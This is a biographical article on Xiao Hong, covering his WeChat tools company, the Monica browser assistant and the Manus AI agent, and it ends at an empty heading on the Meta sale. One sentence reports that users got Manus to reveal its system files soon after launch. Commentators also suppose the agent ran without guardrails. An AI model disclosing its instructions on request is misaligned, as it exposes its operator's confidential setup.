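# Xiao Hong, founder and chief executive of Manus: career and companies

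## Nightingale Technology: from student projects to WeChat tools, 2015–2022

Xiao Hong (肖弘), who goes by Red in English, is the Chinese founder and chief executive of Butterfly Effect, which makes the AI agent Manus. In AI Proem's *'Mens et Manus', the story of Manus. Its brains and hands*, his co-founder Ji Yichao says Xiao makes the company's final strategic decisions. Meta agreed to buy Manus, and in 2026 China ordered the companies to undo the sale. By then Xiao had spent about ten years making software that runs on other companies' technology, first Tencent's messaging app WeChat and later large AI models.

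The software industry calls this kind of business the application layer. Companies in it use AI models or platforms owned by others, such as social networks, to build products that people will pay for. In *Xiao Hong (Red)*, the blogger 立委 (2025) reports that Xiao compares this to the personal computer. Intel kept producing faster chips, and Microsoft kept using up the extra speed in software whose benefits ordinary people could see.

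Critics call such a product a "wrapper", or a "shell" in Chinese, because it passes users' requests to someone else's AI model. They use the word to suggest that the maker has little technology of its own. Xiao has never seemed much bothered by it. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Manus* (2025) quotes him telling investors that perfecting the shell is "still a big deal".

An API is an interface that lets one company's software call on another's. The owner decides which functions to open, to whom and at what price, and can later change these terms. An AI agent is software in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. GeekPark's live-streamed discussion *AI Agent, Destined to Explode?!* (2025) named an agent's core abilities as perceiving, planning and acting. For example, an agent can open an airline's website and rebook a flight,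 rather than just explain how, as a chatbot would. Manus is an agent that relies on several outside models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to Innovators Under 35's *Yichao “Peak” Ji* (2025).

Xiao's first company, Nightingale Technology (夜莺科技), launched both of its main products before ChatGPT existed. Its dependence was on Tencent.

### Student tools in Wuhan

Xiao graduated from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan around 2015. He was already making tools for WeChat as a student. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that his "academic performance was quite poor" and that he teamed up with classmates who had stronger technical skills.

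In a three-hour podcast interview, Xiao recalled that as a student he had earned enough money to take his friends from the technology club to dinner every day at a northeastern Chinese restaurant near the university. He advised students to feed their most talented classmates as often as they can, because after graduation the same people will expect Michelin-starred restaurants. He was joking about how expensive engineers become, but the advice also describes how he came to have a technical team despite his bad grades.

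He launched Nightingale in 2015 and kept it in Wuhan, far from the investors and large technology companies of Beijing.

### Yiban and the account editor

Nightingale's first successful product, Yiban (壹伴助手, or Yiban Assistant), served people who run WeChat official accounts. An official account is a channel inside the app that a newspaper, a shop or a single writer can use to send articles to followers. Authors work at a computer, on a Tencent web page with a text editor, an image library and readers' messages.

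Some of these accounts became substantial businesses. Zhao and Shi (2019), in *Popular WeChat Account Valued at 2 Billion Yuan Snapped Up*, report that Shenzhen-listed Qtone Education announced a share swap to acquire the channel of the writer Wu Xiaobo. Few accounts were worth nearly that much, but many people spent their working days in Tencent's editor, and removing even a small, frequent annoyance was worth some money to them.

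Yiban removed a good many of them. Its page in the Chrome Web Store, where users of Google's browser download extensions, gives a list of functions:

- Authors can insert decorative layout elements into an article, including ones they have made themselves.
- They can search for animated images, stickers and copyright-free pictures without leaving the editor.
- One click copies an article from any website into the account's library and adds a copyright notice.
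- The plugin sends an alert when a reader's message contains a chosen keyword.
- It also reminds authors to add the link to the original article, which they tend to forget.

On the same page, Nightingale says Yiban won a hackathon, a short programming contest, held by the technology outlet PingWest. A profile of Xiao carried by 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, calls it a Tencent hackathon. The company's own description is probably more reliable.

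Yiban was a browser plugin. After the browser loaded Tencent's editing page, the plugin ran its own code there to find a known element, such as the toolbar, and add its buttons beside it. This did not require Tencent's cooperation, so Tencent had no duty to give warning before it changed the page. If a Tencent programmer renamed or moved the toolbar, the plugin could no longer find it, and the buttons vanished or stopped working. Nightingale's engineers therefore had to repair Yiban whenever WeChat changed its code.

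According to the 36Kr profile, Yiban reached more than 2 million users, and annual revenue passed 10 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million). ChinaTalk covers the same years but gives neither number, so the profile is the only source here for both. The two figures are at least compatible. Even if all the revenue came from Yiban, it would be about five yuan per user per year, which would fit a product that most people used for free or tried and dropped.

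### One million yuan, then refusals

ZhenFund, an early-stage investor in Beijing, put 1 million yuan (about $150,000) into Nightingale in 2016. Its partner Liu Yuan handled the investment, and the fund later backed Xiao's second company too. Nightingale then struggled to raise more money. The 36Kr profile describes a series of investors who turned Xiao down and one fund that would invest only on harsh terms.

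They objected that Tencent could build Yiban's functions into its own editor and give them away if they were useful, or block the plugin if it came to dislike it. Either way, a company with 2 million users might lose them within weeks, through no fault of its own.

Nightingale replied that the maintenance protected it. Anyone could copy Yiban's buttons in a few weeks, but few would bother to keep them working for years through every change to WeChat's code. This is a reasonable answer to the threat from other small companies, but a weak one to the threat from Tencent, which owns the page and would not have to keep up with another company's changes.

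Tencent had little to gain from shutting Yiban down, which may have protected it better. A plugin that helps people publish more articles on WeChat is good for WeChat. Tencent also often let outsiders build such tools and invested in the ones that grew. Caixin Global's *Seeking Corporate Customers, Tencent Raises Its Stakes in WeChat Marketers* (2019) covers Tencent's investments in Youzan and Weimob, two much larger companies that help merchants sell through WeChat. By the end of 2018, outside developers and businesses had released more than a million "mini-programs", small apps that open inside WeChat.

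That habit was also a danger to a small company, because Tencent could invest in a competitor. But Tencent's backing did not guarantee a good business. Youzan lost HK$839 million in 2018, up from HK$135 million the year before, and Weimob went from a small profit to a loss of 1.09 billion yuan. Nightingale had 1 million yuan from ZhenFund and could not raise more on acceptable terms, so it could not have sustained losses anywhere near that large and had to live on what its customers paid.

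### Weiban and the end of WeTool

In 2019 Nightingale released a second product, Weiban Assistant (微伴助手), this one for Enterprise WeChat, the version of WeChat for companies, which Tencent calls WeCom in English. Employees use Enterprise WeChat to talk to each other and can also add customers who have ordinary WeChat, so a shop assistant can stay in touch with hundreds of buyers through a work account. Chinese marketers call such an audience the "private domain" because the business can message these people directly without paying for an advertisement each time.

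Weiban helps a business manage those contacts. The fullest description is in *Global Offering*, the October 2025 prospectus of Mininglamp Technology, which now owns Weiban. A customer scans a code in a shop or on a web page and becomes a contact of one of the staff. The business can then send tailored messages to chosen customers or groups with a click, track who buys, and measure which messages worked. The subscription price depends on the functions the business wants, the number of employees using them and the length of the contract. Some of the features in the prospectus, such as AI-written articles, date from after Xiao's time.

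Unlike Yiban, Weiban requested customer data and sent messages through an API that Tencent had opened for the purpose. It therefore had Tencent's permission, and page redesigns no longer broke the product. But a documented interface is also easier for other developers to use, so the work of maintaining the product gave Nightingale less protection against rivals.

That permission soon proved valuable. Many small merchants relied on WeTool, which automated personal WeChat accounts without Tencent's authorisation, until it shut down in 2020 after Tencent moved against it. ChinaTalk reports that Weiban became the standard alternative, and the 36Kr profile says its number of users rose twentyfold within a week. Weiban was only about a year old and its starting number of users may have been small, so the figure is better evidence of how suddenly WeTool's customers needed a replacement than of how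 large Weiban had become.

WeTool's end also proved the sceptical investors right that a platform owner could shut down a popular tool within days. But they had not expected Nightingale to have the platform's permission when that happened.

It is hard to say how much of this was foresight. The blogger 立委 reports that Xiao, half as a joke, advises founders to guess what the next AI model will be able to do, build the product for it in advance, and wait. 立委 adds that the same strategy had worked at Xiao's first company, but doesn't name the product. Weiban is the obvious candidate, since Xiao had built it for Enterprise WeChat a year before merchants were forced to look for a tool of that kind. He could hardly have known when WeTool would close, but it ran without permission and was always at risk.

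Accounts differ on what investors did next. The 36Kr profile lists HSG, the venture firm then called Sequoia China, among those that refused Xiao. ChinaTalk reports that Sequoia China and Youzan both offered to invest after WeTool closed in 2020. The accounts could both be true. HSG may have refused during the lean years after ZhenFund's investment, when the product was a browser plugin that Tencent might break at any time, and changed its mind by 2020, when the company had an authorised product and many new customers.

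### The sale to Minglue

Minglue Technology (明略科技; Mininglamp Technology in English), which sells data and marketing software to large companies, eventually bought a majority stake in Xiao's company. News accounts, including ChinaTalk's, describe the deal as a purchase of Weiban and give no price. Mininglamp says that in March 2021 it bought 61.77% of Wuhan Yeying (Nightingale's Chinese name) for about 185.8 million yuan in cash, or a little under $29 million.

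That price values the whole of Nightingale at around 300 million yuan. The sellers did not receive all of the 185.8 million, because part of it was paid into Nightingale as registered capital. In its account of the purchase, Mininglamp does not name the sellers or say how the proceeds were divided, so Xiao's share remains unknown. ChinaTalk calls the deal his first major financial success, which seems fair for a company that started with 1 million yuan of outside money.

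Mininglamp very probably acquired Yiban along with Weiban, since it bought a stake in Nightingale rather than in a single product. In its prospectus, Mininglamp also claims more than 250,000 paying users for official-account management, which is what Yiban is used for. It reports that over 230,000 businesses were customers of its WeChat tools as a whole in June 2025. By October 2025, it had raised its stake in Nightingale to 88.67%.

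The WeChat tools had many users but modest revenue. Excluding its flagship advertising software, Mininglamp's marketing revenue for 2024 was about 74 million yuan, which includes both the WeChat tools and an online form builder called Jinshuju. The business Xiao founded therefore brought in at most about 5% of the group's sales. It had grown well beyond the 10 million yuan given in the 36Kr profile but was still small for a Chinese technology company.

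Mininglamp had less reason than a venture fund to fear Tencent. Its main business already depended on data that media platforms supplied through APIs, and no contract obliged them to keep supplying it. Tencent and HSG were also Mininglamp shareholders before its 2025 listing. If both already held their shares in March 2021, they gained indirect stakes in Nightingale, even though investors had expected Tencent to crush it and HSG may once have turned it down.

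Xiao went to work for the new owner and left in 2022, according to ChinaTalk, to start the company that made Monica, a browser assistant built on other companies' AI models.

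## Monica: a browser assistant built on other companies' models, 2022–2024

Xiao founded Butterfly Effect about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Feng's South China Morning Post article *Chinese AI agent Manus transcends chatbots, founder of start-up Butterfly Effect says*. ChinaTalk writes that he left his previous employer because he sensed the potential of large AI models. But in a January 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated in part, Xiao admitted that he had not believed in AI's potential at first and "remained cautious" even in the autumn of 2022, when GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was causing great excitement.

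It is unclear what Butterfly Effect meant to make in its first months. Its first product, Monica, came out in March 2023.

### Products over models

In the same interview Xiao gave two reasons for not training his own model. He would not consider it without "sufficient business scale", which a new company lacks. He also expected Chinese cloud providers to sell model services alongside computing power and adapt those services to each customer. A start-up with its own model would then have to compete with those providers.

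The first reason is well supported. Fortune (2025) put the cost of building a cutting-edge system from scratch at tens of millions of dollars. It also cited Chinese media reports that Butterfly Effect had raised more than $10 million by March 2025. If the total was close to that figure, two and a half years of fundraising would not have paid for one such system.

The second reason also has some support. Feng describes a price war among the companies that trained models, and quotes Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complaining that more than 100 competing Chinese models had wasted computing power in 2023. Low prices help companies that buy models at the expense of those that sell them. But Monica relied heavily on American models, so Xiao's forecast about Chinese cloud providers better explains why he stayed out of the model business than how he would get models for Monica.

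Investors were slow to take an interest in products. Xiao recalled that in February 2023 one investor was looking for large models and would not discuss products however he asked. Xiao launched Monica, an application built on large models, in March. By then, he said, valuations had plummeted and people had realised that a single application of this kind might not work.

Monica faced the risk that a model company would build the same product. OpenAI supplied Monica's first model and also sold ChatGPT to the people Monica wanted as customers. Xiao's earlier WeChat tools had similarly depended on a platform owned by Tencent. According to 立委, Xiao has said that application companies and model companies should not be put "in opposition". That is a sensible attitude for a customer, but it would not stop a supplier from competing with Monica.

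### The example of Poe

Xiao found a partial answer in Poe, a chat service from the question-and-answer site Quora. In April 2023 Semafor described Poe as one place to try AI services from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, hoped it would become a kind of web browser for AI.

Xiao believed Poe was the fastest-growing product in the world after ChatGPT that March and April. He considered it "essentially a shell" and based his remark to investors about perfecting the shell on it. He concluded that users wanted several models in one place and that Butterfly Effect should offer that. Monica added all the major models in the first half of 2023.

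This also made Monica less dependent on any one supplier. A product built on WeChat had no other platform to move to, but a company that already offers both GPT-4 and Claude can keep operating if one of them becomes too expensive or unavailable. It would still lose some customers, since many people ask for a particular model by name.

### How Monica works

Product Hunt's *Monica* (2023), a page on a site where developers announce new software, dates Monica's launch to 5 March 2023. OpenAI had opened the ChatGPT API to developers four days earlier. The first version could chat, translate, rephrase and explain text on any web page, and included more than 80 templates for advertisements and other copy.

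Suppose that someone is reading a long article and wants a summary:

1. The reader presses Cmd+M, which opens Monica beside the page. Because Monica is a browser extension, it can read the text of the page, and the reader doesn't have to copy anything.
2. The extension combines that text with the reader's request, often using a template that spells out the task for the model.
3. A layer of Butterfly Effect's own software chooses a model, or follows the reader's choice, and adapts the prompt to it. It might shorten an article that is too long for the model to take in at once.
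4. The model writes the summary on its owner's computers and returns it through the API, and Monica displays it next to the article.

In May 2024, Butterfly Effect told users on Monica's Chrome Web Store page that they did not need a ChatGPT account. The company therefore had to pay the model's owner for users' requests, which gave it a good reason to limit free use and charge for a Premium plan.

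Monica's advantage over a chatbot was that it could suggest a task before the user typed a request. 立委, summarising Xiao's view of how AI products developed, contrasts Monica with Jasper, an earlier writing tool that made users fill in a target audience and a theme, and with ChatGPT, which let them type a request in ordinary language. Monica could see that a user had an article open and offer to summarise it.

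AI Proem reports that Ji Yichao, who later led the technical work on Manus, compared Monica to sashimi, which is only as good as the fish. A better model improved Monica, but it also improved every rival that used the same model.

*Monica 4.0*, Luo's December 2023 announcement of a new version of Monica, listed models including GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, and tools for images, video and PDF files. In November 2024, Butterfly Effect launched Monica Code, an assistant that works inside code editors.

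### "ChatGPT for Google"

ChinaTalk writes that Xiao originally designed Monica as a "ChatGPT for Google" plugin. *ChatGPT for Google* is also the name of a separate extension that displays an AI answer beside search results. In January 2025, its store page listed Butterfly Effect as the developer and showed 2 million users.

Butterfly Effect very probably bought this extension, which a programmer known as wong2 started on 4 December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. The *chatgpt-google-extension* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, preserves wong2's notice of 20 February 2023 that the extension "has been acquired". The notice does not name the buyer, but several lines in wong2's feature list, such as "Custom trigger mode", reappear word for word on Butterfly Effect's store page, so the two extensions are almost certainly the same product. Another company could have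 owned it between wong2 and Butterfly Effect.

wong2 had published the code under an open-source licence, so anyone could already reuse it. A buyer would have been paying mainly for the name, the store listing and the existing users. If Butterfly Effect was the buyer in February 2023, it already had an audience when Monica launched two weeks later.

### Could a junior programmer copy it?

Critics of Monica usually said that any junior programmer could build the same thing. The history of "ChatGPT for Google" supports this criticism. Its developer, wong2, started with an idea small enough to build in a free afternoon, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, and had a buyer by February 2023. Many similar assistants soon appeared in the Chrome store.

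Monica's defenders reply that the hard part is making an assistant work everywhere. Websites lay out their pages differently, and the extension has to find the article among the menus and advertisements, then keep finding it after a redesign. Even wong2's extension, which only had to handle ten search engines, came with special instructions for Brave and Opera users, and Monica was supposed to work on every website. Monica's makers also had to connect each new model, adjust the prompts to it and keep older models running.

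Nightingale had defended its WeChat plugin with a similar argument. The argument is somewhat stronger for Monica because no single website can break the whole product, but Google owns both Chrome and its extension store.

Monica grew despite the copying. In March 2025 it had 3 million users on the Chrome store and 24,100 ratings, up from about 16,500 ratings in May 2024. The user count includes people who never paid, and adding the 2 million users of "ChatGPT for Google" would count some people twice.

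Monica's revenue is harder to establish. AI Proem, drawing on an interview with Ji, calls Monica a cash cow that allowed the company to take its time over Manus, but gives no sales figure. Butterfly Effect was still updating Monica in January 2026, ten months after Manus appeared, according to its store page.

### Selling abroad first

Xiao aimed Monica at consumers outside China because he thought that market was "larger" and "more commercially viable", and he said the domestic market seemed more challenging. Monica's website appeared in more than a dozen languages and, as ChinaTalk noticed, did not mention China. The store pages list a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., as the developer.

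Monica used models from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not offer them in mainland China. ChinaTalk found that Monica's website appeared to be blocked there, but Butterfly Effect told users on the Chrome store that the extension worked in every country, including those where ChatGPT was restricted.

Xiao said that none of the founders had lived abroad for long when the company started, and that their English had peaked in high school and declined at university. He joked that he would have worked with a founder who had lived in the United States instead, had one been around. But he believed that the much larger overseas market would cover the "tuition fees" while they learned. He has since urged other Chinese entrepreneurs to be more aggressive about going abroad.

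### User data

Xiao thought data could help the company compete with rivals that could use the same models. In remarks that ChinaTalk translated, he called the data collected through the browser plugin "critical" and "one of the key assets we need to grow". He said that private data and information about what users were doing would set the company apart, but conceded that this might not guarantee success.

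ChinaTalk found this worrying. It pointed out that Monica's free extension requested very broad access to browser data, including permission to log keystrokes, and compared Xiao's plan with the advantage TikTok has gained from its users' data.

Monica needs some of that access to function, because an assistant that works on every website must be able to read every website, which may include a bank statement or a private email. Google's disclosure form for developers groups keystroke logging with clicks and scrolling under "user activity", so a developer who ticks that box may be collecting any of them. The mention of keystrokes therefore does not establish that Monica logs them. ChinaTalk cites no case in which Butterfly Effect misused the data it collected.

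Butterfly Effect discloses that its "ChatGPT for Google" extension handles personal communications, payment information and user activity. It declares that it does not sell the data outside approved uses or use it for purposes unrelated to the extension's core function. Those terms could still allow the company to use people's reading habits to improve an assistant, which seems close to what Xiao had in mind. Users have to rely on the company's word about which uses it allows.

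### Early funding and the ByteDance offer

ZhenFund provided the seed money for Butterfly Effect too. Tencent and HSG invested in the Series A, which must have been satisfying for Xiao after the refusals he had faced at Nightingale.

Accounts disagree on the funding dates. ChinaTalk places ZhenFund's backing in 2022 and the Series A in 2023, while later accounts date the seed round to 2023 and the Series A to November 2024. The later date for the Series A seems more likely, because ChinaTalk also reports that the company closed a round at the end of 2024. It doesn't name the investors, but this may well be the same round. Alternatively, Tencent and HSG may have invested twice.

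The late-2024 round valued the company at nearly $100 million. Reports cited by Fortune suggest that the company had raised only a little over $10 million in total by the following March. If so, investors in that round bought at most about a tenth of the company.

Earlier in 2024, Xiao had reportedly turned down a much lower offer of about $30 million from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Feng traces the story to the Chinese outlet Leiphone and adds that neither company immediately responded to a request for comment. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance planned to absorb the team and its technology into Doubao, its own AI assistant, and Monica would have lost its separate place in the market. AI Proem reports that ByteDance would not raise its offer because it thought the company was worth no more.

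The price alone was a good reason to refuse. ByteDance was offering less for Butterfly Effect, Xiao's second company, than the roughly $46 million at which Mininglamp's 2021 purchase had valued his first, Nightingale. Monica was bringing in money, so he could wait, and by the end of the year investors valued Butterfly Effect at more than three times ByteDance's offer.

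## Manus: the co-founders, the product and its reception, 2024–2026

Butterfly Effect began work on Manus in October 2024 and released it on 6 March 2025. During that time the company supported itself with income from Monica. Xiao had two co-founders on the project: Ji Yichao (季逸超), the chief scientist, who calls himself Peak in English, and Zhang Tao, the chief product officer.

### Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao

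Ji was well known in Chinese technology long before Manus. As a teenager he wrote Mammoth, an iPhone browser, and earned more than $300,000 from it, according to *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* (2026), a listener's notes on an interview with him. In 2012 he founded Peak Labs with money from ZhenFund and Sequoia China. Feng reports that Ji was the youngest person on Forbes China's "30 Under 30" lists in 2012 and 2013.

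ChinaTalk writes that Ji dropped out of high school at 17 to develop Mammoth. AI Proem, drawing on interviews with Ji, writes that he graduated from the High School Affiliated to Peking University, which let him skip classes he disliked. The second version is closer to Ji's own account and probably right. The story about dropping out may have come from the skipped classes.

At Peak Labs, Ji built Magi, a search engine that extracted facts from web pages and linked them together. He says it failed because he underestimated the advantage established search engines got from their data. He then got early access to OpenAI's GPT-3 and was shocked that one general model could compete with many specialised systems like his. He now speaks of a "model lottery", in which a company may train a good model and still have no product that anyone pays for. Xiao had stayed out of the model business from the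 start, and Ji came to the same view after years of building the technology himself.

Sources differ on when Xiao and Ji began working together. ChinaTalk says they teamed up in late 2022 to start Monica. But according to the interview notes, Ji worked on language models at another start-up and spent time as an entrepreneur in residence before he joined Xiao for Manus. AI Proem also names the marketing chief, Huijie, as a co-founder of Monica, but not Ji. Ji probably joined when Monica was already running.

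Zhang came from product management. *Meet the Monica Team*, an unofficial page about the company, describes him as a former vice president of Sensors Data, a Chinese analytics company, and a former international product lead at ByteDance. PMTalk's *From Zero to One* also lists Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app, among his past work. Neither source gives dates. At Butterfly Effect he also led Dodoboo, a drawing app for children.

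Ji is in charge of the technology, while Zhang handles product strategy and much of the public communication. Xiao makes the final decisions on strategy. AI Proem reports that Ji enjoys only one part of bringing a product to market and admires Xiao for managing all of it. Ji also calls Xiao "really normal", which he means as high praise in an industry full of obsessives.

### From a browser to an agent

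Before Manus, the team spent about six months on a browser with built-in AI. AI Proem places this work in 2025, but Manus was in development by October 2024, so the browser almost certainly came earlier in 2024. A small model on the user's own computer would have controlled the browser, which could have lowered costs and improved privacy.

Ji gave several reasons for dropping it:

- Models small enough to run on the user's computer, with around 3 billion parameters, were much worse than the best models in the cloud. A browser needs the internet anyway, so working offline gained little.
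- The AI and the user got in each other's way when both tried to control one computer.
- People could do short tasks faster themselves, and for long ones they had to keep the computer awake.
- Few people change browsers, as the makers of Arc, another new browser, had found.

The company also already had Monica, and the team could not say what a browser would give users that Monica couldn't.

The better idea came from Cursor, a code editor in which an AI writes much of the code. The team noticed that people who were not engineers also used it, talking to the AI about problems other than programming and letting it write whatever code the solution needed. Ji concluded that programming was a general way of getting things done on a computer, and that most people would be happy never to see the code.

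The team gave the AI its own computer in the cloud, with a browser and programming tools, and hid the code from the user. Users could now close their laptops and come back later, which dealt with most of the browser's problems. Ji wanted to sell to "prosumers", people who aren't technical specialists but will pay for good work tools, rather than build "China's Cursor" for programmers.

The name Manus is Latin for "hand" and comes from the motto of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *mens et manus* ("mind and hand"). In Manus' *The First Annual Letter*, from March 2026, the team recalls that an early version took an hour to rebuild one of the team's products, when the original had taken more than a month. The letter doesn't name the product, so it is hard to judge how impressive this was.

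### How Manus screens résumés

The launch demonstration included résumé screening. A recruiter could, for example, upload a compressed folder of fifty résumés and ask for a ranked list of candidates for a sales job.

A model first turns the request into a list of steps, such as opening the folder, reading the files, choosing criteria, scoring the candidates and writing up the result. In *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025), Yong Qian, an entrepreneur who tried the service at launch, described such a list and said Manus worked through it one step at a time, fixed problems as they arose and asked questions when it needed new instructions.

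Manus does its work in a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer on a shared server. The company's *Introducing Wide Research* says one runs behind every session. The original design isolated each machine from the others and discarded it afterwards.

The model then chooses an action, the machine carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next one. The model might write a command to open the folder and a short program to extract the text. If one résumé is a scanned image and the program returns nothing, the model can try software that reads images. It can also use the browser to look up what a candidate's former employer sells.

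Xiao sees a feedback loop as the difference between an agent and a chatbot. He told Tencent's news site that an agent is "more like a human being" because it acts on its surroundings, collects feedback and uses it as a new prompt.

Fifty résumés may be too much text for the model to process at once, so the agent can save notes to files on its machine and reread them when needed. It then writes a spreadsheet, which it can check for layout mistakes such as overlapping text, and gives the recruiter the file to download.

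A Manus task takes far more computing than a chat does. TMTPost's *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法*, an October 2026 analysis of the company, cites an earlier report in The Information that Manus paid Anthropic about $2 for an average task. Manus says its average task took 15 minutes in April 2025 and just under four minutes by that October, when it released version 1.5.

### The models behind it

Butterfly Effect said at launch that Manus used several models but did not name them. Users soon got Manus to reveal its system files, which pointed to Anthropic's Claude. On 10 March, four days after the launch, Ji confirmed on X that Manus ran on Claude and on fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, so the company had done some training of its own. The extent of that work is uncertain because the company published no detailed paper,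 code or model weights with the release.

### The launch and the invitation codes

Ji presented Manus in an English-language video that drew more than a million views within twenty hours. People needed an invitation code to use the product, and few codes were available.

China Daily reported that codes were reselling for nearly 100,000 yuan (about $13,800) on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace. Shine's *A 'DeepSeek moment for AI agents' as China launches Manus* gave a starting price of 400 yuan, or about $55. The highest figures are probably asking prices, since anyone can list a code at any price and ChinaTalk doubted that anyone had paid them. The company denied having any official paid channel, according to TechNode's *China’s AI agent Manus gains traction amid growing demand for autonomous AI* (2025).

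Many people took the codes for a marketing trick. Zhang blamed limited server capacity and, according to VnExpress' *New Chinese AI agent Manus sparks industry buzz*, admitted that the team had prepared only for the traffic of a demonstration. AI Proem's author at first admired the codes as a publicity stunt, but changed her mind after an employee and later Ji gave the same explanation. The shortage seems to have been real, but the company still chose who got early access and favoured YouTubers and other influencers. The waiting list reached 3.5 million people before Manus opened to everyone in May, according to RAISE Summit's *Manus AI Founder, Tao Zhang*.

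### The GAIA scores

The company also claimed record results on GAIA, a test of general AI assistants. GAIA has more than 450 questions at three levels of difficulty, and the harder ones require more steps and more tool use. Each question has a single short answer, so a program can mark it.

On its launch page, Manus compared its scores with those of Deep Research, the research agent OpenAI had released a month earlier. Both companies counted one attempt per question. The last column below shows the top entry on the GAIA leaderboard, which CustomGPT.ai Research Lab submitted in June 2026.

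| Level | Manus, March 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | Previous best | Leading entry, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 86.5% | 74.3% | 67.9% | 97.85% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 91.82% |
| 3 (hardest) | 57.7% | 47.6% | 42.3% | 87.76% |

Manus had a clear lead over OpenAI's product on the easiest and hardest questions, but only a slight lead on the middle ones. The company tested Manus itself and took OpenAI's figures from its announcement, so the comparison was not a side-by-side test under the same conditions.

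The 2026 entry scored higher on GAIA's hardest questions than Manus had on the easiest. Manus did not specify whether it used GAIA's public or private set, so the two may have answered different questions, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points. GAIA's organisers have closed the leaderboard for the public set because it was "no longer informative".

GAIA did not fit the product well, because it is scored on whether the agent gives a correct word or number, while Manus was selling finished reports, spreadsheets and websites. Ji later put more weight on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on the kind of projects companies give freelancers.

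### "Half-finished", and quickly copied

Early users disagreed about how good Manus was. Derya Unutmaz, a cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, praised its results but found it slower than Deep Research. Others complained of crashes and factual mistakes. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product" and suspected the company had rushed it out to attract investors.

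The revelation about Claude revived the charge that Xiao's company made wrappers. Within days of the launch, developers from MetaGPT, an open-source agent project, published a free imitation called OpenManus and said they had built the prototype in three hours.

OpenManus showed that the basic loop was not secret. But a prototype that can attempt many tasks may still fail at most of them, and Manus's defenders, like Monica's before them, argued that the main work was making the product reliable on ordinary websites. Ji said that building agents meant "doing 1000 small things right, not 3 big things". He compared Monica to sashimi and Manus to a cooked seafood dish, in which the cook matters as well as the fish.

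A little evidence supported this. On a ChinaTalk podcast that March, the policy researcher Dean Ball said he tested agents by asking them to book a train ticket on Amtrak's website. He said OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, consistently failed, while Manus succeeded on its first attempt. Shawn Wang, who runs the AI engineering community Latent Space, said Manus had also beaten Operator in side-by-side tests by the community's members.

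A comparison based on one train ticket is weak evidence, and the crashes were also failures of reliability, even if overloaded servers caused many of them. But Operator came from a company with far more money and its own models. If Manus could beat it with rented models, the software around the model had some value. Ball worried about how long that value would last. He thought the next agents from the big laboratories might easily outcompete Manus, and said that as an investor he would be concerned.

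### The Cloud Computer, Manus 2.0 and Cue

The disposable machine suited tasks with a clear end, like the résumés, but was less suited to a website or a daily report, which need somewhere to keep running. On 30 April 2026 Manus introduced Cloud Computer, a permanent machine that users can buy. It keeps files, installed programs and running processes even when the user's own computer is off.

Manus 2.0 followed on 28 September. The index of posts on the company's blog, Manus (2026), shows that version 1.6 came out on 15 December 2025, the date some online references give for 2.0. Users could already schedule tasks for a set time. In version 2.0, events such as an incoming email, a Slack message or a change in advertising results can also start a task.

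The new version also replaced the "harness", the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. Manus calls the new one Cascade. In an announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), the company said that Cascade used 23.2% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process), finished tasks in 28.2% less time and cost 32% less to run than the old harness. The company's figures come from "one tested configuration", and it did not describe the tasks. Similar savings on ordinary tasks could matter a good deal to Manus, which pays for every token.

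A day later Manus launched Flex, which lets customers connect their own account with a model provider. They pay the provider directly for the model and pay Manus for the machines and other services, so in effect they are buying something close to the "shell" by itself.

Cue, a separate app released with Manus 2.0, gives each agent an email address, a phone number, a wallet and a computer. *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's example of three agents in a group chat planning a launch event in New York. One looks for venues, another makes a shortlist and the third drafts the presentation. Agents can also take the user's calls and order food in a restaurant. Cue is in early access and, like Manus at its launch, requires an invitation code.

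An agent can pay from the wallet only within a budget that the user sets. Manus did not say in its announcement whether the budget applies to each purchase or to a longer period, whether the user has to approve payments, or who bears the loss if an agent buys the wrong thing. The budget is separate from the credits that Manus charges for its own services. Its team plan starts at $20 per person a month for 4,000 shared credits, and companies that want to cap each employee's use need the more expensive Enterprise plan.

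Shopping agents also depend on retailers allowing them to use their websites. On 21 September, a week before Cue appeared, Amazon blocked Meta's new personal agent, Muse, as unauthorised, according to TMTPost. Manus faces the same risk on any large website, as Nightingale's browser plugin did on Tencent's site.

### Xiao on work and safety

In the annual letter, Xiao sums up the idea behind Manus as "AI shouldn't just think, it should also do." The team says it aims to build an agent that works around the clock.

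In remarks that ChinaTalk translated, Xiao suggested that the white-collar life "may be a detour for mankind". He argued that for most of history people combined physical work with spiritual and cultural life. In his view, large numbers of people began to sit still all day doing intense mental work only in about the last hundred years, and diabetes and high blood pressure have spread as a result. He hopes that if AI takes over the desk work, people will work fewer hours, look after their health and spend more time on culture.

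Xiao's attractive picture depends on office workers keeping an income when they lose the work, and he did not explain how they would. Ji, more modestly, says the team never designed Manus to replace people and thinks of it as a tool that spares them some work.

Xiao seems to have said very little in public about AI safety, misuse or regulation. The writer Rohit Krishnan said on the ChinaTalk podcast that he had looked for comments by Xiao on safety and "could not find one thing". Krishnan was speaking only days after Manus launched, and the lack of public comment does not show what Xiao thinks.

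Ball said on the same podcast that he would be very surprised if the company had a safety framework, though he had not checked its website thoroughly. He believed that Manus had no guardrails and that this was probably part of why it outperformed Operator. Krishnan was less worried. He thought the agents of the time raised engineering and misuse problems, which developers could solve only by building agents and letting people try them.

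## The sale to Meta, its reversal and Xiao's present role, 2025–2026

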